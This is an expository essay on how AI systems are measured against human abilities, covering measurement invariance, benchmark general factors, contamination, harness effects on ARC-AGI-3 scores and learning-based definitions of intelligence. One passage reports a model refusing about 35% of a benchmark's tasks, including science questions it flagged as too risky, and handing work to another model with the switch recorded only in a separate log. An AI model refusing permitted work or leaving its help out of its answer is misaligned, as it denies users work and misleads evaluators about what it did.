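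A test has *measurement invariance* if two test-takers with the same level of the underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

where *X* is the score, *ξ* is the ability, *y* is a particular level of it, *g* is the group and F gives the probabilities of the possible scores. Repeating digits backwards fails this condition as a measure of reasoning in people and programs. A person who could barely reason would hardly ever get a perfect score, while the one-line program always does.

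As *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, psychologists examine this thoroughly when they move a test from one group of people to another. They often use a simple model of each test item:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *α* is a constant, *ε* is noise and the *loading*, *λ*, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the loadings differ between two groups, the item works differently in each. When the scores are standardised, *λ*² is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains.

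Sühr and colleagues tested whether a personality questionnaire measures the same traits in language models as in people. To measure open-mindedness, one item asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it explained only about 6%. GPT-4's answer therefore does not mean what a person's would, perhaps because the item measures open-mindedness badly in a language model, or perhaps because the model has no such trait.

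A hundred runs of GPT-4 are an odd substitute for a population, and the model gave the same answer every time on 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* by testing 17 different models for sexism, racism and moral views. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some ran in the opposite direction.

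These results are a warning, but they concern traits and attitudes. Tests of ability are less prone to this failure, because a model can claim to be fair-minded and then behave unfairly, but it cannot solve an equation by claiming to be good at algebra. Ability tests still need to be checked separately, which requires results from many systems, and so far AGI Scores have been published only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

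### The general factor in people and in AI

Scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively in people, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. This pattern is why psychologists speak of a general factor. To see how strong the factor is, they calculate how much of the variation in all the scores a single dimension can account for. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is

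(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If every pair among ten tests has a correlation of 0.45, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.45) / 10, or about 50%, of the variance in standardized scores. It would explain 10% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they always agreed. Studies of people typically find 40% to 50%.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. For the final version, published in 2024, they started with 3,862 language models from a public site and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than is usual in people.

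Part of the difference comes from the tests. Six of the 12 tests had 300 or more questions, which would exhaust a person, and long tests give steadier scores that correlate more highly with each other. With only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the 12 covered vision, short-term memory or speed, so they were also more alike than the parts of a full intelligence test.

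The two researchers called what they had found "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only *achievement*, meaning expertise a model has absorbed from training. Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence for achievement was stronger, because a test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the test-taker.

Benchmark scores may also correlate because developers give some models far more computing power and data than others, which improves nearly everything a model does. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, model size had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor. Sühr and colleagues suggest that correlated benchmarks may mostly measure the resources that went into training, which may or may not be the same as intelligence.

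### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked the factor over time, using data on 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores are missing. Only 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science. One dimension accounted for 90% of the variance in those 19 models' scores on the five benchmarks.

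He then dropped the science benchmark, which left 22 models with complete results, and divided them by release date:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that developers stopped using the same approach and their models began to specialise.

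Four models are far too few to show this, as he acknowledges. To see what chance would produce, he shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, and about one shuffle in 20 put 64% or more of the variance on a single dimension. Chance produces high figures even more easily with four models, so the 64% is compatible with either no general factor among them or a strong one.

Another problem is that newer models generally score higher on all the benchmarks. This can make the scores correlate, just as height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five core benchmarks. When Krakauer removed this trend, the 90% fell to 77%, but all ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explained some, but less than half, of the factor's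 apparent strength.

Krakauer's better evidence for a decline comes from the five core benchmarks, where the figure fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He argues that progress over time cannot explain the fall, because the models in each period came out within months of one another. But the second period lasted about a year and the third only six months, so general improvement would have raised the second period's figure more. Benchmarks also stop separating models once most score near the maximum, which weakens the correlations even if the models' abilities have not changed.

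In larger samples from 2026, a single factor still explains most of the variance in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79% for leading models. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested 83 models in six creative fields, one factor explained 81.5% of the variance and remained after the researchers allowed for differences in reasoning.

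The factor does not capture every difference between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number that predicts its benchmark scores well, but also cites an analysis that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, often Anthropic's Claude models, are strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics. The factors found also depend on which models and tests are studied. An earlier study of 29 models, summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

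AI systems therefore seem to have a general factor, but it is little help in measuring how close they are to AGI under the well-educated-adult definition. Correlations show whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another, but not how good any of them are. If every model lost 50 points on vision, the correlations would not change. An ability that no model has would not appear, because there would be no differences to correlate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so a factor analysis of models like them would not reveal their most serious weakness.

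### The dispute over CHC theory

Psychologists also disagree about the theory that supplied the ten abilities. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2019 papers on the theory's limitations, one by Wasserman and one by Canivez and Youngstrom. They describe challenges to the theory and the consequences for research, clinical practice and policy.

Carroll accepted the general factor at the top of the hierarchy, but Horn did not think it was a real ability. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, which almost everyone accepts, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. The pattern could arise without such a capacity if every test draws on many of the same small processes, or if developing one ability in childhood helps others develop. Other critics, such as Howard Gardner, think a general factor hides the more informative differences between abilities.

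Psychologists also disagree about how many broad abilities there are and how to divide them. Ilić and Gignac count about 16 in the current version of CHC theory, of which perhaps seven dominate research, while *A Definition of AGI* uses ten. Some of these abilities are hard to separate even in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which reading and writing correlated at 0.91 with specialised knowledge. Some psychologists argue that reasoning about new problems is practically the same as the general factor.

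The AGI Score depends partly on how abilities are grouped. Merging the three kinds of memory into one ability would raise GPT-5's total, but merging general knowledge with reading and writing would lower it from 57% to 53%.

A theory of human abilities might also not fit machines. Ilić and Gignac chose tests to represent four CHC abilities and expected to find all four beneath the general factor. Their planned model gave impossible results, including negative variances. Their revised model had only one group below the general factor, and it combined knowledge with reading and writing. They admit that their reasoning tests were weak, so the result does not show that machines lack a separate reasoning ability. Still, nobody has yet found the CHC hierarchy in AI systems.

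*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates the different uses of CHC theory. Testers can use it as a checklist to avoid filling a benchmark with one familiar type of question, even if machines do not share the structure of human abilities. Researchers need further evidence from machines to claim that the ten scores measure ten real capacities of a machine, or that they predict how it will perform elsewhere. The checklist is a good reason to use the theory, and the dispute among psychologists does little to weaken that reason.

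### Questions that the model has already seen

A language model's training data may include the questions in a test, sometimes with the answers. This is called *contamination*. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain type of problem and has memorised the answers to half of a public test. It will get all of the memorised half right and 60% of the rest, so it will score 80% on the test but only 60% on new problems of the same type.

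*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) compares contamination to coaching and leaked questions in human exams. The problem is worse in machines, because a model can train on far more text than any pupil could read. Contamination also undermines measurement invariance, especially on tests of reasoning, which are meant to present unfamiliar problems. If a person has never seen a puzzle and a model has trained on thousands like it, the same score is evidence of different things.

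*A Definition of AGI* accuses some companies of inflating their results in this way and recommends that graders rephrase the questions or use similar but different ones. Rephrasing catches a model that has memorised the wording, but not one that recognises the underlying problem. New questions that developers have never seen are a stricter test, provided they are not just old ones with the numbers changed.

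A lower score after such a change does not prove contamination, since the new questions may be harder. Testers can check this by giving both versions to people. Sühr and colleagues describe how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks with new pictures. The models' ranking stayed the same, but their accuracy changed. Old benchmarks may therefore be better for ranking models than for measuring how good each one is. Even the ranking is reliable only among models with the same training data, so it is a poor guide to how models compare with people.

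A steady average can also hide changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The typical model's average score changed by less than 1 percentage point, but its results on individual questions changed by about 7 points on average. Gains on some questions almost cancelled out losses on others.

### When a score supports predictions about other tasks

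People usually test a model to predict how it will perform elsewhere. Reynolds examines when a score can support such a prediction by asking whether the test and the new task match in five respects: the system, the kinds of case, the working conditions, the outcome that counts and the time period. Wherever they differ, someone has to show that the difference doesn't undermine the prediction.

Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly on a benchmark that supplies the relevant documents. A law firm uses it in a product that searches for the documents itself, and the firm's lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the drafts. If the search misses an essential case in 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos would still be seriously wrong. Both original figures could be accurate, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts.

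Companies that sell legal research tools have made this mistake. According to Reynolds, they advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. Researchers tested two of the leading tools and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

A prediction can fail even when the studies match in all five respects. Suppose lawyers review 100 drafts from a model with a high benchmark score and 100 from a model with a low one, and catch 90% of the faulty drafts overall:

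| | High-scoring model | Low-scoring model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Faulty drafts that the lawyers catch | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Faults expected to remain at a 90% catch rate | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Faults that actually remain | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The high-scoring model makes fewer mistakes, but they are subtle omissions that lawyers overlook, while the other model invents citations that are easy to spot. After review, the model with the better score produces the worse memos. The correct calculation is

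P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*)

where *B* is the benchmark score, *D* is the state of the draft, *Z* is a fault in the final memo and the sum covers every possible state *d*. The overall catch rate ignores *B*, so it gives the right answer only if review works equally well for both models.

Agreement between tests does not show that they measure the same thing in machines as in people. In Jung and colleagues' study, the models' scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, much as psychological theory predicts, but neither score predicted the models' behaviour.

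The AGI Score is far broader than a legal benchmark, but Reynolds argues that adding subjects does not by itself show that a system is general. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial puzzles may have a general ability, or it may depend on features that all those tests share, such as short tasks, familiar formats and complete information. Testers have to change those features to find out which explanation is right.

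To find out whether the AGI Score predicts performance on some other task, researchers would have to compare the two across many systems. Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone are not enough, because GPT-5 does better on almost any measure. For a particular use, it is often easier to test the system on a sample of the actual work, although the result is weak evidence of how well it would do in any other use.

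### What tests of separate abilities can still diagnose

Hendrycks and his co-authors also defend their tests more modestly, as a way to pinpoint weaknesses. A system can complete a broad task by using a strong ability to compensate for a weak one, and a narrow test makes that harder. This defence does not depend on measurement invariance. A model that cannot recall a shopping list after two days is no use for that task, whatever the same result would mean about a person.

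The defence is convincing when the test is nearly the same as the ability people care about, as with remembering a conversation, transcribing speech or doing arithmetic. It is weaker for tests that psychologists use as indirect signs of something else. Hardly anyone needs an assistant that can sort cards by a hidden rule, so the card-sorting test matters only if a system that passes it also adapts to other unannounced changes. The evidence for that link comes from people.

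Failures are also easier to interpret than passes. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin note that a model may give a correct answer through sound reasoning, a memorised pattern or a lucky association. A failure on an easy task shows at least that the system cannot be relied on to do it under those conditions, though not why. GPT-5's trouble with Raven's puzzles in picture form, for instance, seems to have come mostly from difficulty seeing them.

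Testers can find such causes by changing one thing at a time, which is easier with machines than with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model can start each attempt afresh, so practice and tiredness do not affect the result, and that researchers can alter its training or inputs and see what changes. Without such experiments, GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning is much weaker evidence than its zero for long-term memory storage, which records something the model plainly could not do. The 7 depends on puzzles that psychologists have shown to indicate wider ability only in people.

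## Should an AI be tested with its tools, memory and surrounding software?

A calculator helps a person get more sums right, but few people would say it makes that person more intelligent. Similarly, testers who let an AI model use every available tool may give it credit for the work of a search engine, but if they take the tools away, they may end up testing a system that nobody uses.

A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. When an AI assistant books a flight, for example, the harness gives the model the user's request and standing instructions, sends its queries to a travel site, returns the results and clicks the buttons the model selects. It may also let the model run programs, keep files from one day to the next or pass part of the job to another model. Changing the harness can greatly change the result, even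 if the model's weights stay the same.

### Workarounds and components

*A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for the use of a strong ability to make up for a weak one, such as a long context window in place of long-term memory. A programmer can put a company's entire code into the window, and the model will then work as if it remembered the project. But that much text can overload the model's attention, and the model has to process the code again in the next session.

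Another contortion is to use search in place of accurate recall. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no growing record of its own experiences. A search engine can find the date of the Congress of Vienna, but not what a colleague said in yesterday's meeting. A searchable store of private documents helps with the meeting, but the paper describes database lookup as a poor substitute for memory that improves a system's understanding of its work. According to the paper, people who mistake these workarounds for real abilities may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

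Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Their reasons are mainly practical. Companies often keep the inner workings of their products secret, the parts may be impossible to separate, and results for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product people use. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, and they make the comparison with the calculator themselves. They also concede that if a system can look up the answers to a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They would therefore decide which tools to allow test by test. Their framework counts tool use as an ability in its own right, so a complete ban would not suit it.

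The two positions differ less than they seem to. Hendrycks and his co-authors graded GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software decides how much thinking each question needs, so they were testing more than the model alone. They would also accept an added component for long-term memory, such as a small set of extra weights that keeps changing as the system gains experience.

If a component of that kind and a file of notes do the same job, it is hard to see why only the component should count. The better objection is that notes do the job badly, which testers can check. A system with a notes file might remember a few preferences for two days but lose track of a month of corrections to a project. If it can also keep track of the corrections, the notes are, for practical purposes, its long-term memory.

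### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, the choice of harness changed a widely reported result by 37 percentage points. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

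Both harnesses gave Astra the information it needed to solve the games, but they differed in what it could carry over from one move to the next. Astra can reason privately before it answers. With the Standard harness, it had to choose what to keep in visible notes. The Provider Adapter also kept the private reasoning, which ARC Prize could not read. When a game grew long, the adapter replaced earlier material with a summary, a technique called *compaction*.

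ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
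| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of averaging several. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, it finished about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

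The bottom row complicates the usual explanation that the adapter helped by preserving private reasoning. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping the rest of the conversation probably accounts for much of that gain. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with effort set to "none" than to "low", perhaps because it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, where it could save the results.

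OpenAI had already found a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

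Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness, while Sol reached only 38.3% with both settings on. This suggests that the new model contributed at least as much as the new settings, though the comparison is rough because Sol's result comes from the public games and Astra's from private ones. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role.

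### Is preserved reasoning an outside aid?

Preserved reasoning is more like ordinary memory than like a calculator, which does part of its user's work, because it only stores work the model has already done and adds no one else's knowledge of the game.

The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. A person under conditions like those of the Standard harness would forget their reasoning after every move and have to rely on notes. Most people would probably need more moves to finish. The Provider Adapter is therefore the fairer of the two harnesses for comparing AI with people. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex both preserve it.

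ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the scores easier to compare, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That demand may be reasonable, since a well-educated adult can write useful notes. But a low score with the Standard harness is weak evidence that a model is below human level, because nobody has tested people under the same restrictions. Astra's 62.7% is better evidence of how well it decides what to write down.

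Both scores measure how Astra handles a game it is seeing for the first time, so they don't show whether it has long-term memory. A model could score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and still get zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI Score.

The boundary between a model and its surrounding software moves, so testers cannot rely on the simpler rule of counting only what is inside the model. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI later built it into o1. A tester who had excluded it as an aid to GPT-3 would have had to accept it as part of o1. Outsiders also cannot always tell where the boundary is, since a company can run tools on its own servers and return only the model's answer.

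It is more useful to ask how much of the thinking came from the model and how much from the people who built its harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness built at Duke University, and zero without it. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The Duke researchers' strategy suited only the first game, so much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to them. In an extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves.

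François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, took a similar position after OpenAI published its results for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, as long as the testers report the settings and the cost. That standard allows preserved reasoning but not a replay of human moves.

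Tools that a model makes for itself are harder to judge. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own programs. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. This required understanding the game, so it is more impressive than using a calculator that someone else built. But the human players could not run programs, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

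Access to such tools does not guarantee a good score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several coding systems that scored 99% or more on the public games by July 2026. One of them, baseline1, writes a working simulation of each game in Python and uses it to plan. ARC Prize's own adaptation of OpenClaw, another agent harness, also had memory and could run code, but scored only 5.2% in May.

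### Rules for a fair test

Testers should state the conditions next to the score, including the reasoning effort, the tools, what the system can remember and the cost. ARC Prize leaves extra tools off by default and promises to declare any it turns on. It does not allow web search, which could leak its private games. Its policy also calls for each ARC-AGI-3 score to be clearly labelled with its harness, but ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary list, gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model without naming the harness. The scores rise by 92 points from GPT-5.6's 7.78% to GPT-6's 99.95%, but Astra would have shown a rise of only 55 points with the Standard harness.

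People in the comparison group need the same tools as the AI, which Burnell and colleagues treat as a minimum condition. If an AI with a calculator gets 99% of a set of sums right and people without one get 80%, the AI leads by 19 points. If people with calculators get 98%, the lead shrinks to 1 point, so most of the original gap came from the calculator. Some aids, such as saving private thoughts to a server, have no exact human equivalent. Testers should then match what the aid does, for example by letting both the person and the model remember their earlier plans.

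It also helps to report results with and without aids, as ARC Prize now does for the two harnesses, although in April 2026 it had planned to use no harness for its official scores. A model that answers 70% of history questions from memory and 98% with a search engine has a weak memory but is still a good research assistant. The 70% belongs under recall in its cognitive profile, but someone deciding whether to use the model will find the 98% more useful, provided the search engine will be available.

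Finally, testers should not credit one system with what another achieved. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which appeared within days of company leaders' claims that AGI had arrived with Astra. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

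The same confusion can arise within a single task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical jobs, and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so a careless tester could have missed it. The evaluators reported separate results for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and tasks it completed with help from Opus 4.8. The tasks it completed alone were not a fair sample of the exam, because many of the missing ones were science questions that it had flagged as too risky.

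A model's score can also reflect another model's work if it is given that model's notes. In *ARC-AGI Arcade*, an experiment by the agent-software company Agno, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 out of 100 without help. With notes from GPT-5.6, which had already learned the games, it scored 96.42 and used a third as many tokens. Sharing notes is a good way to get cheap results from a small model, but only the 37.33 measures how well Gemini could work out the games for itself.

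## Would the ability to learn new tasks be a better measure?

Gemini 3.7 Flash played games well with notes from GPT-5.6 after largely failing to work them out for itself. A tester who counts skills would give it full credit. On the learning view of AGI, intelligence is the capacity to acquire skills rather than the skills a system already has, so the notes invalidate the result as a measure of intelligence.

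Suppose two people apply for a job as an interpreter. One speaks six languages, including English and French, but has tried for years to learn a seventh and failed. The other spoke only English and French until recently, then learned to hold a conversation in Turkish within two months. If the job is a French conference tomorrow, either will do. If it will involve languages the employer can't yet name, the second applicant is the better choice.

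Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish definitions of AGI based on what a system can already do from those based on what it can learn to do. They prefer definitions based on learning, partly because these suggest an obvious measurement, how quickly a system adapts to a new task.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return, and an *environment* is whatever it acts on, such as a maze, a market or a game of chess. Their formula is

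Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set *E*. The symbols mean the following:

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided the total reward on offer is limited.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
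- *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

The formula measures only reward, but the agent has to learn in order to do well across all the environments, because it does not know at the start which one it is in.

Simpler environments get more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter based this on Ockham's razor, the principle that we should first try the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A world in which the sun always rises has a shorter program than one in which it stops rising on a particular day, so an agent that expects the sun to keep rising gets the higher score. The weights also keep the sum of scores from becoming infinite, which could happen if infinitely many environments counted equally.

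Goldfeder and colleagues call the measure infeasible because no learning method is best at every possible problem. But they rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which gives every problem equal weight. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler problems more weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns can do better than others on average.

The main difficulty is that nobody can calculate the score. To find *K*(μ), someone would have to show that no program shorter than their candidate produces the same environment. Some of the shorter programs may run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that do. The score also depends on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that practical problems would have to be solved before their measure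 could become a usable test.

### Skill per unit of experience

François Chollet came closer to a usable test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His starting point was that developers can buy skill. Given enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by programmers, a system can reach almost any standard at a single task and still be useless at everything else. He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". His full formula is long, but its core is a fraction:

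intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts the task, and experience is what it goes through while learning. The difficulty of generalising depends on how much the final test differs from the practice.

For example, two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 5 hands and the other after 50,000. A test of skill would give them the same score. If they started with the same knowledge, the quicker program learned 10,000 times more efficiently from its experience. But if its developer had already trained it on a nearly identical game, the five hands would be much less impressive, because most of the learning would have happened earlier.

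The exact quantities in Chollet's formula also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them either. Instead, he designed a test meant to keep prior knowledge and experience small and roughly equal for everyone. The test, ARC-AGI-1 (originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and draws only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

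### How the puzzles wore out

The test stayed hard for AI for an unusually long time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI approaches scored below 20% until 2024, whereas two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made rapid progress, and by November 2026 the best models scored 98.5%.

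ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. A typical puzzle takes people about 300 seconds instead of 30. The benchmark remained difficult for AI systems for less than two years. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in ARC Prize's annual contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from a better ability to learn new tasks. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, describes how a developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation suspects that this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours.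 The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code that ARC puzzles use.

A specialised system can also do surprisingly well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters (adjustable internal values), a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model. Its makers trained it from scratch on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of the public puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one processor. Nobody would call this model general. Chollet's definition accounts for the training by counting it as experience in the bottom half of his fraction, but a leaderboard percentage leaves it out.

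### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 handmade games in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The only instruction is to win. Players have to discover what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers also avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

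Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player should have learned so far. To limit the role of luck, the designers required that random moves solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the tutorials. They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

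The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the puzzles.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

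If the human baseline is 10 actions and a system takes 100, its score is (10/100)², or 1%, instead of the 10% it would get without squaring. A system that takes 20 actions scores 25%. In practice, official testers stop a system after five times the baseline to save money, so a system that needed 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score nothing for that level.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. The table shows an imaginary system that gets stuck on the fifth level.

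| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | stuck | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

Its score for the game is 4/21, or 19%, although it completed two thirds of the levels. A system that beats the baseline on a level can earn up to 115% for that level, which can offset a lower score on another. But it must complete every level to reach 100% for the game.

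### Who the human baseline represents

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This is true in the limited sense that a game qualified if at least two of about ten first-time players finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study, which tested 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco.

In the published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were successful. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 out of 14 finished the hardest. The private games are harder than the public ones. No public game has more than ten levels, and a player who misses only the last of ten can score at most 45/55, or 82%. At least 197 of the attempts therefore scored below 90%, so Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90% can't be right.

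The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Weaker players drop out, so the baseline for the last level of a hard game may come from two or three unusually good players. At launch, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best player, and gave no credit for beating that person. It relaxed the rule after finding that one lucky run could set the baseline for a level.

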